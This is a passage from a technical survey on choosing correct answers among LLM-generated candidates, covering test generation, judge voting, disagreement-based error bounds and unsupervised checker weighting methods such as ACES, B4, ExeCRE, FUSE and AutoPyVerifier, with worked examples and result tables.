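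*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Some of the agreement is due to chance, because a multiple-choice question has few wrong options. Weaker models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy.

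*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is expected. But surprises affect human forecasters too, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

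### Tests written after the code

These studies compare programs with programs, or answers with answers. For a selector, it matters just as much whether the tests share the programs' mistakes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, examined one way this can happen, when the model sees a faulty program before it writes the tests.

The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on Python tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, whose tasks often require software libraries. Each model wrote ten programs per task. For each task, the researchers chose the faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests, considering only programs that ran and failed no more than half. The same model then wrote tests, either in a new conversation where it saw only the task description or in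 a continued conversation that already contained the faulty program as its own earlier reply. A fault counted as detected if the faulty program failed a test that the benchmark's correct program passed.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, and tests written after the code detected about 14%. Detection fell for all five models when they wrote tests after the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Showing the program in a new conversation lowered detection by a similar amount. Once a model could see the program, adding the task description raised detection by only about two points, which suggests that the tests followed the code much more than the description. Prompts that asked the model to reason step by step or verify its tests did not solve the problem.

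The tests' expected outputs are the likely cause of the difference, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not directly measure how many were right. The number of tests doesn't explain it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests with the self-verification prompt as it did from the description alone, but those tests detected fewer faults. Coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, doesn't explain it either. Nor do the inputs, because the description-only tests detected more faults even though their inputs were often less likely to make the faulty program behave differently from the correct one.

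The result supports the usual practice of generating tests without showing the model any candidates. It also suggests that coding agents may miss more faults when they write a program and then test it in the same session. But the description-only tests still missed three quarters of the faults. One reason is that the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect. Another may be that the model misread the description in the same way twice. Separating these explanations would require a different model to write tests for the same faulty programs, which the experiment did not include. The experiment also did not measure how often the tests rejected correct programs, which matters when using tests to choose among programs.

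### When more judges lower precision

If one verifier is unreliable, it seems natural to ask several and follow the majority. Iyengar derives the exact condition under which this makes things worse. Let T<sub>k</sub> be the probability that a majority of k judges accepts a correct candidate and F<sub>k</sub> the probability that it accepts a wrong one, with k odd to avoid ties. As before, p is the share of candidates that are correct. Putting these rates into the earlier success formula gives the precision ceiling

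pT<sub>k</sub> / (pT<sub>k</sub> + (1 − p)F<sub>k</sub>).

This is lower than the ceiling with one judge exactly when

F<sub>k</sub>/F<sub>1</sub> > T<sub>k</sub>/T<sub>1</sub>.

Majority voting lowers the ceiling if it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. The share of correct candidates affects how far the ceiling moves but not the direction.

For example, suppose half of the candidates are correct and a judge accepts each of these with probability 0.9. Among the wrong candidates, 40% are plausible and a judge accepts each with probability 0.7, while it accepts each of the other 60% with probability 0.05. A single judge then accepts 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 31% of the wrong candidates. The last column of the table shows the results if each judge instead had the same 31% chance of accepting every wrong candidate.

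| Judges | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Precision ceiling | Ceiling if all wrong candidates were equally plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 31% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 97% | 32% | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 36% | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Very many | 100% | 40% | 0.71 | 1.00 |

As the panel grows, a majority vote rejects nearly all the wrong candidates that a single judge would rarely accept, but it accepts nearly all of those that a single judge would usually accept. Three judges still help slightly, because the gain on correct candidates is larger than the loss on wrong ones. Beyond three, the acceptance rate for correct candidates has almost no room to rise, while the rate for the plausible wrong ones keeps rising from 78% towards 100%. A single judge has the same error rates in both versions of the example, so testing one judge once per candidate wouldn't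 reveal whether a larger panel would help.

Iyengar found both outcomes in real data. The candidates were answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and each call went to one of eight model judges at random. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, a majority vote worked much better:

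| Nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers, multiplied by | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers, multiplied by | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling per task | 0.718 to 0.717 | 0.569 to 0.638 |
| Change in success, in percentage points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

The gain on GPQA grew with the number of candidates, from 1.2 points with four to 4.8 with 64. On MATH-500, increasing the number of calls to nine lowered the ceiling on 61% of the tasks but raised it enough on others that the average barely changed.

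These verifiers are judges, not written checkers. Running a written checker again normally gives the same verdict, so the closest equivalent to calling a judge again is having the model write another checker. The chance that a judge accepts a candidate then corresponds to the share of the checkers the model might write that would accept it. The condition also applies to written checkers if the selector accepts candidates by majority, but the measured rates do not. A panel of eight different judges may also vary more than many checkers written by one model.

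Choosing the program that passes the most checkers is less vulnerable to shared errors than accepting every program that passes a majority. In the example with half the candidates correct, a correct candidate would pass about 90% of a large set of checkers and a plausible wrong one about 70%. The majority rule accepts both, but the most-passes rule chooses a correct one. A shared error makes the most-passes rule fail only if a wrong program passes more checkers than the correct ones do, as in the duplicates example, where the wrong programs passed seven tests and the correct ones three.

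### Disagreement between programs as a warning

Programs can also reveal errors without any expected outputs. If a task has one right output for each input and two programs return different outputs, at least one of them is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a bound. Let E be the probability that a randomly sampled program gives a wrong output on a random input, and let I be the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs. The probability that at least one of two programs is wrong can't exceed the sum of their individual error probabilities, so

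I ≤ 2E.

The error rate is therefore at least half the rate of disagreement. In the duplicates example, two random programs disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, so at least 21% of the outputs are wrong. The true figure is 70%, but it would be 30% if the programmer had wanted the other reading. Disagreement shows that some programs are wrong, but not which ones.

Valentin and colleagues had 16 models each write ten programs for every task in HumanEval and a hand-checked part of MBPP, then compared randomly chosen pairs of programs on 1,000 generated inputs. Among tasks where some program gave a wrong output, the compared programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. If each input has only one right output, a disagreement means at least one program is wrong, so there are no false alarms.

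Detection depends on how varied the programs are. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs detected 40% of the tasks with errors, ten detected 72%, and fifty detected 81%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81%. Using ten times as many inputs added only three percentage points.

The method can't detect an error that all the programs share. On MBPP tasks where the researchers saw no disagreement, an average of 19% of the outputs were still wrong, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some of these errors may come from ambiguous descriptions or faulty reference programs. But an ambiguous description can also cause all the programs to make the same mistake. If the model in the duplicates example had always kept one copy, all the programs would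 have agreed on the wrong output.

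## How can a selector discount bad checkers without labels?

Counting passes gives a misleading checker the same weight as a good one. To weight checkers better, a selector needs to know how well each one separates correct programs from wrong ones. Measuring this directly requires knowing which programs are correct, which is what the selector needs the checkers to find out. Several methods estimate it without labelled examples. They all use agreement as evidence, treating a checker as more reliable, or a program as more likely to be correct, when it fits the overall pattern of verdicts.

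Sun and colleagues calculate how much ideal weights would gain. Give each checker j a weight w<sub>j</sub> of zero or more, and score a program by adding up the weights of the checkers it passes. If d<sub>j</sub> is the checker's discriminative power and n programs are wrong, the earlier guarantee for counting passes becomes

success ≥ 1 − n × exp(−R/2), where R = (Σ w<sub>j</sub>d<sub>j</sub>)² / Σ w<sub>j</sub>².

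R is largest when each useful checker's weight is proportional to its discriminative power and misleading checkers have weight zero. With tests like CodeGen's, the earlier guarantee of 90% success against eight wrong programs required about 720 equally weighted tests, but would require about 80 with ideal weights.

### Comparing each checker with the rest

ACES, Sun and colleagues' method, estimates these weights from the pass matrix alone. It sets one checker aside and ranks the programs by how many of the other checkers they pass. It then pairs every program that passes the held-out checker with every program that fails it. The checker's agreement with the rest, G, is the share of these pairs in which the passing program ranks higher, with ties counting as half. This is the area under the ROC curve from earlier, with the held-out checker's verdicts in place of the programs' true labels.

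To see why G is informative, draw one program that passes the held-out checker and one that fails it. Let p again be the share of programs that are correct, t and f the checker's true and false positive rates, and s the share of programs that it accepts. The passing program is correct with probability pt/s, and the failing one is wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − f)/(1 − s). The product of the two is the chance that the checker has this pair the right way round. The chance that it has the pair the wrong way round is the same expression with f(1 − t) in place of t(1 − f). The difference between the two chances is

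p(1 − p)(t − f) / (s(1 − s)).

Now let A be the probability that the other checkers rank a random correct program above a random wrong one. If the held-out checker has the pair the right way round, the others prefer the passing program with probability A. If it has the pair the wrong way round, they prefer the passing program with probability 1 − A. If both programs are correct or both are wrong, the chance is one half. Putting this together gives the leave-one-out identity:

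expected G − 1/2 = p(1 − p)/(s(1 − s)) × (A − 1/2) × (t − f).

If A is above 1/2, expected agreement is above 1/2 for useful checkers and below 1/2 for misleading ones. The proof assumes that a program's results on different checkers are independent given whether the program is correct.

G alone would favour checkers that nearly all programs pass or nearly all fail. Suppose half of the programs are correct and A is 0.8. A checker that accepts 10% of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones has an expected agreement of 0.66. One that accepts 55% of the correct programs and 45% of the wrong ones has 0.53, although both have a discriminative power of 0.1. ACES removes this distortion by multiplying by s(1 − s). Its closed-form weight is

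w = max(0, G − 1/2) × s(1 − s).

If A is about the same whichever checker is held out, this is proportional to the checker's discriminative power, apart from random variation. Sun and colleagues prove that A exceeds 1/2 for every held-out checker if the average discriminative power of the m checkers is greater than 2√(ln 2/m). This threshold is 0.07 for 500 checkers and 0.17 for 100. Tests as good as CodeGen's, which average 0.11, would meet it if there were at least 230 of them. Individual checkers can be arbitrarily misleading, provided the average is high enough.

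### The four programs again

In the earlier example of four programs for adding two numbers, the correct programs A and B pass tests 1 to 3. The faulty program C passes tests 2 to 5, and the faulty program D passes tests 3 and 4. Every program passes test 3, so ACES drops it.

Programs A, B and C pass test 2, and D fails it. On the remaining tests (1, 4 and 5), A, B and D pass one each and C passes two. A and B tie with D, and C beats D, so the agreement is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 2/3. Three of the four programs pass test 2, so its weight is (2/3 − 1/2) × 3/4 × 1/4 = 1/32. The table shows the same calculation for each test, first with the original five tests and then after adding two correct tests that A and B pass and C and D fail.

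| Test | Discriminative power | Agreement, five tests | Weight, five tests | Agreement, seven tests | Weight, seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 2/32 |
| 2 | +1/2 | 2/3 | 1/32 | 1 | 3/32 |
| 4 (wrong) | −1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (wrong) | −1/2 | 2/3 | 1/32 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 6 and 7, each | +1 | | | 3/4 | 2/32 |

With the original tests, ACES gives no weight to the best test and keeps a wrong one. The average discriminative power is zero, so the other tests give no reliable ranking to compare a held-out test with. Program C passes both tests that have weight and wins with a score of 2/32, while A and B score 1/32 each. After the two correct tests are added, both wrong tests lose their weight, and A and B beat C by 9/32 to 3/32.

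Plain counting would also choose correctly from the seven tests, by five passes to four. Sun and colleagues constructed a case in which the weights make a difference, with eight programs, ten tests and an average discriminative power of 0.04. A wrong program ties with the best correct one at six passes each. The closed form puts 90% of the weight on one useful test and 10% on another, which places two correct programs first. But it gives no weight to a test that separates the correct and wrong programs perfectly, because the misleading tests have distorted the ranking it uses.

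### Recalculating the weights

The optimised version of ACES deals with this by updating the ranking as the weights change. It searches for non-negative weights, adding up to one, that maximise

Σ w<sub>j</sub> (G<sub>j</sub> − 1/2),

where each agreement G<sub>j</sub> now comes from the weighted votes of the other checkers. The search starts from equal weights and moves in small steps, using a smooth approximation of G. Slightly better weights give a better ranking, which can raise the agreement of a useful test that the first ranking had made look bad. In the constructed case, this puts 99% of the weight on the three best tests and ranks all three correct programs above all five wrong ones.

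Before the search, the method shortlists the 24 or 32 programs that pass the most tests. It lacks the closed form's guarantee. The search can end at weights that are only locally best, and because it rewards agreement, it can strengthen a wrong consensus.

Sun and colleagues tested both versions on the GPT-3.5-Turbo programs and tests described earlier. The figures are the percentage of problems for which the first-ranked program was correct:

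| Rule | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random program | 68.38 | 58.75 | 66.80 |
| Most passes | 80.49 | 69.51 | 68.62 |
| CodeT | 78.05 | 67.87 | 71.90 |
| ACES, closed form | 82.93 | 71.34 | 71.19 |
| ACES, optimised | 84.15 | 74.39 | 72.37 |

The optimised version gained 3.66 points over equal votes on HumanEval and 4.88 on HumanEval+, or six and eight problems out of 164. On MBPP it beat CodeT by only two problems out of 427, and the closed form did worse than CodeT. The step size and the shortlist differed between benchmarks. Other reasonable settings changed the results by up to two points, a sizeable part of the gain, and without labels, users cannot tell which settings are best.

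The gain came mostly from problems with both useful and misleading tests. On 89 such MBPP problems, equal votes chose a correct program 35 times, the closed form 46 times and the optimised version 52 times. On problems where most tests were good, every method was right at least 97% of the time.

Most of the improvement comes from giving good tests more weight rather than from removing bad ones. When Sun and colleagues removed the tests with an agreement of 1/2 or less and counted the rest equally, success rose by only 0.61 points on HumanEval and did not change on HumanEval+. Their weighting keeps at least 94.8% of the useful tests, but the shares they published imply that it also keeps about half of the misleading tests on HumanEval and two thirds on MBPP. Most of those misleading tests have a discriminative power close to zero, so they do limited harm.

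The appendix adds three models from 2024. On HumanEval, the better version of ACES beat equal votes by 1.2 to 2.4 points. A harder benchmark, LeetCodeDataset, gives a more mixed picture:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random program | 14.64 | 20.54 | 20.68 |
| Most passes | 14.04 | 23.25 | 17.11 |
| ACES, closed form | 17.54 | 28.07 | 25.00 |
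| ACES, optimised | 15.35 | 21.49 | 19.74 |

Here the closed form is best for all three models. The optimised version does worse than equal votes for one model and worse than a random choice for another. This reverses the two versions' ranking in the main experiment, and a user cannot tell in advance from the pass matrix which version to run. The closed form is the safer choice because it has no settings to tune and never did worse than equal votes in these comparisons of the first-ranked program. It also needs less data, and did better with 100 tests per problem than equal votes did with 500.

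### Scoring a whole explanation of the matrix

B4, the rule that Chen, Hong and colleagues proposed in 2024, scores groups of programs that pass exactly the same tests, rather than rating checkers one at a time. For each group, it assumes that the group's programs are the correct ones and that the tests they pass are the right tests, then calculates how probable the whole pass matrix would be under that assumption. It returns a program from the group with the highest score.

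The probability depends on four unknown rates: the share of programs that are correct, the share of tests that are right, and the chances u and v that a wrong program passes a right test or a wrong one. B4 averages over the possible values of each rate, weighted by a prior, a distribution that expresses which values are plausible beforehand. If the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, and the event in question happened k times out of n, the average is proportional to

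B(k + a, n − k + b), where B(x, y) = ∫ z<sup>x−1</sup>(1 − z)<sup>y−1</sup> dz, with z running from 0 to 1.

The score is the product of four such terms, which explains the name. The counts for the addition example are:

| Unknown rate | Prior (a, b) | If A and B are correct | If C is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs pass right tests (u) | (1, 1) | 3 of 6 | 6 of 12 |
| Wrong programs pass wrong tests (v) | (1, β) | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
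| Programs are correct | (α, 1) | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Tests are right | (α, 1) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Chen, Hong and colleagues based the priors for u and v on rates they measured on HumanEval for five models. The values of u were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so its prior is uniform. Most values of v were close to zero, because a wrong program passes a wrong test only if it makes the same mistake. The prior for v reflects this with a large β. A large α favours big groups of programs that pass many tests, as CodeT does.

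With α = β = 10, the score is 1.20 × 10<sup>−12</sup> for A and B, 1.15 × 10<sup>−13</sup> for C and 1.24 × 10<sup>−15</sup> for D. The correct pair wins by a factor of about ten because, if A and B are correct, only two programs' results have to be explained by chance, compared with three if C is correct. As with CodeT, the second correct program is essential, since without B, C would win by a factor of about 44.

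The choice of prior can also decide the result when the matrix is small. Chen, Hong and colleagues set α to 1,000 and β to between 10,000 and a million in their main experiments. With α = 1,000 and β = 10,000, C's score on the four-program matrix is about 58 times that of the correct pair. Setting β this high amounts to assuming that wrong programs very rarely pass wrong tests, but in this example they do so three times out of four. The settings were meant for matrices with thousands of verdicts, where the data can outweigh the prior.

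In the 2024 comparison described earlier, which used large matrices and models from 2022 and 2023, B4 solved 56.8% to 58.0% of HumanEval problems with CodeGen's programs and tests, depending on β, compared with 51.5% for CodeT. On competition-level APPS problems, it solved 23.1% to 25.2%, compared with 17.3%. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, B4's relative improvement over CodeT was 6.1% to 7.5%, and 10.1% to 12.0% on problems where fewer than half of the programs were correct. With DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, though, two of B4's three settings did slightly worse than CodeT. Sun and colleagues did not include B4 in their comparison, so these results don't show whether B4 or ACES is better.

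### Estimating error rates from agreement

Estimating reliability from agreement is a much older idea than language models. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method to estimate how often several observers make mistakes when they classify the same cases and nobody knows the right classifications. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority opinion. It estimates each observer's error rates against that guess, uses those rates to make a better guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. It assumes that the observers' errors are independent given the true classification of a case.

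*ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to programs that serve as answer keys. For each contest problem, a model writes ten brute-force reference programs. These are too slow for large inputs, but their outputs on small ones can be used as the expected outputs in tests. A single reference program can supply about 2,000 tests, so a mistake in it can make many of them wrong.

The model first describes the format and limits of the input, and ordinary code then draws about 300 random inputs that fit the description. All ten programs run on each input. Treating every different output as its own category would leave too little data per category, so ExeCRE records only whether a program's output matches the most common one. For each input, the unknown quantity is whether the majority or the minority is right. The estimation gives each program a reliability score, which is the sum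 of

- the probability that the majority is right, times the chance that the program is then in the majority, and
- the probability that the majority is wrong, times the chance that the program is then in the minority.

ExeCRE takes its tests from the highest-scoring program if that score is at least 0.95. Otherwise, it adds no generated tests.

Dong and colleagues use a coupon example to illustrate the advantage over a simple vote. The coupon is valid if the subtotal is at least 25 and the basket holds at least three items. Programs A, B and C are correct. D and E wrongly require a subtotal above 25, and F and G wrongly require more than three items.

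| Input | A, B, C | D, E | F, G | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtotal 25, five items | valid | invalid | valid | valid |
| Subtotal 40, three items | valid | valid | invalid | valid |
| Subtotal 25, three items | valid | invalid | invalid | invalid (wrong) |

On the third and last input, the two bugs produce the same wrong answer, so the faulty programs outvote the correct ones. Average agreement with all seven programs is 13/21 for the correct programs and 11/21 for the faulty ones, which barely separates them. Dawid–Skene accuracy estimates, starting from the vote shares, converge to 1 for the correct programs and 1/3 for the faulty ones. The method rejects the majority answer on the third input because the minority answer makes three programs right on every input.

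The correct programs win here because they form the largest group with consistent behaviour. If two more programs had made the same mistake as D and E, the majority answers would stay the same, but the estimates would converge to 1 for those four programs and to 1/3 for the correct ones.

On 182 LiveCodeBench problems, the method was useful but less reliable than its scores suggest. The table shows how often the adopted reference program was correct, ignoring speed, and, among problems with a correct top-scoring program, how many times the method adopted it.

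| Method and model | Adopted programs that were correct | Correct programs adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.2% | 59.7% |
| Model as judge, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.2% | 44.6% |
| ExeCRE, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.5% | 68.8% |
| ExeCRE, GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 69.9% |
| ExeCRE, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 69.1% | 80.9% |
| ExeCRE, Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1% | 62.5% |

ExeCRE adopted more correct programs with Dawid–Skene estimates than with simple agreement, at about the same precision. But with the weakest model, only half of the adopted programs were correct, even though all of them had an estimated reliability of at least 0.95. This estimate measures how well a program fits the inferred pattern of agreement, so it can be high when a weak model's programs agree on wrong outputs.

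Dong and colleagues used the resulting tests to guide repairs. With GPT-5.2, TextGrad, an existing repair method that relies on a model's written criticism, produced objections to already correct programs on an average of 113.2 of the 182 problems. ExeCRE reduced this to 14.0. Final success improved less, from 31.5% to 32.5% with the Qwen model and from 19.4% to 21.0% with Llama, the two models whose training data predate the problems. Evidently, many of the needless objections had not led to broken programs.

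### Combining judges and reward models

A generated test applies to only one task, so a selector has to estimate its quality from that task's verdicts. A judge or reward model can score answers to every question, so the selector can pool evidence across questions. Weaver, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for up to 33 open judges and reward models. It draws on weak supervision, a family of methods that treat the correct labels as unknown, estimate each labeller's accuracy from patterns of agreement, and combine the labels accordingly. These methods usually make some version of Dawid and Skene's assumption that errors are independent.

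Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, compare Weaver with a method of their own that uses no labels at all. (In their comparison, Weaver had the right answers for 5% of the questions.) FUSE builds on a way to read discriminative power directly from covariances. The covariance of two verifiers measures how far their verdicts, coded as 0 or 1, rise and fall together across candidates. If their errors are independent once one knows whether the candidate is correct, then

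covariance of verifiers 1 and 2 = p(1 − p) × d<sub>1</sub> × d<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose that verifiers 1 and 2 have covariances of 0.029 and 0.019 with verifier 3. Verifier 1 then has about 1.5 times the discriminative power of verifier 2. Comparing all pairs in this way gives the relative strength of every verifier. However, we can't tell from the covariances which verifiers are better than random, because reversing the sign of every verifier's discriminative power would produce the same covariances. FUSE resolves this by assuming that more than half of the verifiers are better than random.

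The share of correct candidates, p, comes from the three-way covariance of verifiers 1, 2 and 3, which equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)d<sub>1</sub>d<sub>2</sub>d<sub>3</sub>. Dividing this by the covariance of verifiers 1 and 2 leaves (1 − 2p)d<sub>3</sub>. The result should be the same for every pair combined with verifier 3. If it varies by more than chance would explain, the errors are not independent, which one can detect without labels.

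In practice the errors often aren't independent. Lee and colleagues found that an earlier method based on these covariances did worse than simply averaging the verifiers' scores in 7 of 10 settings. FUSE therefore adds three steps:

1. It turns each verifier's score into a pass or fail, choosing the thresholds so that the ratios above vary as little as possible.
2. It estimates every verifier's error rates from the covariances. From these it calculates the probability that each answer is correct, for every set of three verifiers, and averages the results.
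3. It uses these probabilities in place of labels to fit a logistic regression on the original scores, and returns the answer that the regression rates highest.

The table compares the methods on 100 answers per question by two Llama models, 50 answers by Gemini 3 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, and 50 answers by a Qwen3 model to olympiad problems. The "best verifier" is the one that was most accurate when checked against the true answers, so a selector without labels could not have identified it.

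| Questions and model | Random answer | Average score | Best verifier | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama 70B | 42.9 | 60.1 | 59.1 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| GPQA, Llama 8B | 28.3 | 37.8 | 41.9 | 47.1 | 40.5 |
| MATH-500, Llama 8B | 49.9 | 75.2 | 82.8 | 74.8 | 83.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 51.2 | 54.3 |
| Olympiad problems, Qwen3 30B | 53.3 | 63.8 | 59.7 | 62.1 | 63.8 |

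FUSE never does worse than the average score here, and it loses to the best verifier only on GPQA with the smaller Llama. Its gains are small where the verifiers are weak or already similar. It beats a random choice by 2.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam and only equals the average score on the olympiad problems.

Weaver is less consistent. It does worse than the best single verifier on Humanity's Last Exam and, by eight points, on MATH-500 with the smaller Llama. On GPQA it does better in this comparison, but in Iyengar's results it did worse than a single call to a judge. The two studies used different setups, so they don't settle how Weaver generally performs on GPQA. They show that combining many verifiers can give a worse result than using one.

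Lee and colleagues mixed questions from five benchmarks and gave Weaver labels from GPQA only. With the smaller Llama, Weaver was right 58.4% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the average score and 65.2% for FUSE, which can estimate new weights for each question. Weaver may have done worse partly because a verifier's quality changes with the type of question.

Lee and colleagues did not test FUSE on code. Its last two steps would work on a pass matrix, but the first would not help because a pass/fail test has no threshold to adjust. If generated tests had dependent errors, FUSE could measure the dependence but could not reduce it by adjusting thresholds.

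### When agreement points the wrong way

All of these methods fail if the checkers are misleading on the whole. In the leave-one-out identity, the sign reverses when A is below 1/2, so misleading checkers agree with the rest, and ACES removes the useful ones because they don't. Sun and colleagues found that the average discriminative power exceeded their threshold on 83% of the HumanEval problems with both correct and wrong programs, but on only 71% of those in MBPP. On the 14 MBPP problems with the most misleading tests, both versions of ACES and equal voting each chose a correct program at most once.

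A misreading shared by programs and tests produces this situation. In the earlier duplicates example, seven of ten programs and seven of ten tests keep one copy of each number, while the programmer wanted to remove every copy. If one holds out any of the three right tests, the programs that pass it rank below all the others, so its agreement is 0. Each wrong test has an agreement of 1, so ACES gives all the weight to the wrong tests. With α = β = 10, B4's score for the wrong reading is more than a billion times its score for the intended one. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such misreadings violate their prior for v, since the wrong programs regularly pass wrong tests. The covariance method also fails, because it assumes that the majority of tests, here the seven wrong ones, are better than random.

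A shared error can also lead to a wrong choice when the checkers are initially good on average. In the addition example with seven tests, ACES chose a correct program. If the model then writes two more tests with the same mistake as test 4, the average discriminative power falls back to zero, and program C wins again by 2/32 to 1/32. Removing tests with identical columns would not be a safe remedy, because the correct tests 1, 6 and 7 also have identical columns. Shared errors can distort covariances just as easily. Two verifiers that give the same random verdict on each candidate, accepting half of them, have a covariance of 1/4, the same as two perfect verifiers when half of the candidates are correct.

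Dong and colleagues checked whether shared errors mislead ExeCRE. They took 233 cases in which a model had written both correct and wrong reference programs, and counted the different wrong behaviours in each, since fewer behaviours should mean more shared errors. ExeCRE adopted a wrong program in 10.2% of the cases with a single wrong behaviour and in 10.0% of those with five or more. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness. But in the cases with a single wrong behaviour, fewer than two of the ten programs were wrong on average, so the shared error was usually confined to a small minority. A harder test would use cases where many programs have the same bug, as four do in the coupon example. The 233 cases also exclude every problem on which all ten programs were wrong, where agreement could only have favoured a wrong program.

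## What does a small labelled sample add?

In the duplicates example, seven wrong programs and seven wrong tests outvote the rest, and the selector can't detect this from agreement alone. If one program were known to be correct, the selector could run the tests on it, discard the seven it fails, and return a program that passes the other three.

A user who already has a correct program for a task rarely needs to choose one, so labels often come from other tasks, for which someone has written trusted tests. These labels can't guarantee that a checker for a new task is correct, but researchers can use them to improve checkers that apply to many tasks and to measure how often a model's checkers are wrong. Labelling a few candidates for the task itself makes sense if the same checker will be used on many more later.

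### Repairing the checkers

*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses labels to rewrite checkers. It needs a development set of tasks, a model's outputs for them, and a label for each output. A language model reads examples from the development set and drafts up to three sets of small Python checks. By default, a set of checks accepts an output only if all of them pass. The same checks apply to every task of one kind, such as all the problems in a programming benchmark.

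The system then improves the sets in 20 rounds:

1. It picks the most promising set so far.
2. It runs this set on the development outputs and randomly selects ten wrong acceptances and ten wrong rejections.
3. A model reads these cases and the code, and describes loopholes, conditions that are too strict and checks that add nothing.
4. A second model call writes up to three revised sets, which the system scores and adds to the pool.

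To decide which set is most promising, the system calculates

F1 + α × √(log(1 + T)/(1 + t)) − β × (number of checks) + γ × balance.

F1 combines precision and the true positive rate into one score. T counts all the picks so far and t counts the picks of this set, so the second term favours sets that the search has picked less often. Balance is 1 if the set accepts more than half of the right outputs and rejects more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. At the end, the system returns the set with the highest F1, preferring the smaller one if scores are close.

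GPT-4.1 produced the outputs, and five newer models each ran the whole repair process. The table covers three of those five models and gives F1 for the first draft and the final set. AIME tests competition mathematics, ComplexFuncBench tests function calls, and IFBench tests following detailed instructions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
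| AIME | 60 | 38.8 → 80.1 | 46.7 → 62.5 | 38.8 → 73.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 182 | 47.4 → 79.6 | 38.6 → 64.0 | 37.8 → 37.8 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 240 | 30.1 → 85.1 | 55.6 → 96.4 | 27.7 → 54.0 |
| IFBench | 300 | 28.5 → 42.6 | 29.4 → 81.5 | 39.5 → 59.1 |

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. The scores appear to average two F1 scores, one for right outputs and one for wrong outputs. By that measure, and with GPT-4.1's published success rates, a set of checkers that rejects everything would score about 38.8, 37.9, 27.7 and 39.5 on the four benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5's first drafts all score within a tenth of a point of these figures, so they probably rejected everything. GPT-5.4 mini's improvement on IFBench, from 25.7 to 39.5, matches a change from accepting everything to rejecting everything, and neither set would help a selector.

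The larger gains do require checks that tell right outputs from wrong ones. But Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured those gains on the same labelled outputs that guided the search, and they report the best of 27 settings for α, β and γ. They also tested the finished sets of checks on outputs from a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but used the same tasks. We therefore don't know how well the checks work on new tasks.

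The final checks also differ from ordinary tests because the instructions forbid them to execute code. GPT-5.4's set for LiveCodeBench checks that the answer contains code that looks complete and fits the required interface. It also looks for signs of doubt in the text, such as "probably" or "maybe", and uses sample-test results if another component has supplied them. For AIME, the best set requires the answer to match a "reference answer", a field that a separate model call fills in from the task and the output. If that model works out the answer itself, the check amounts to a model judging the output.

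Pezeshkpour and Hruschka gave GPT-4.1 the best set for each benchmark as a tool and told it to check a draft before answering. Its success rate rose from 39.0% to 42.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, again on the tasks used for the search. They suggest using the sets to choose among candidates but did not test this.

### Weighting fifty checkers with ten labels

Labels can also show which checkers to trust. Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, studied this with room plans and posters. A typical task was to lay out a music room with a piano in one corner and chairs and music stands in a semicircle for a string quartet. For each of the 26 tasks, a user labelled about ten of 100 generated layouts, continuing if necessary until there was at least one right and one wrong example.

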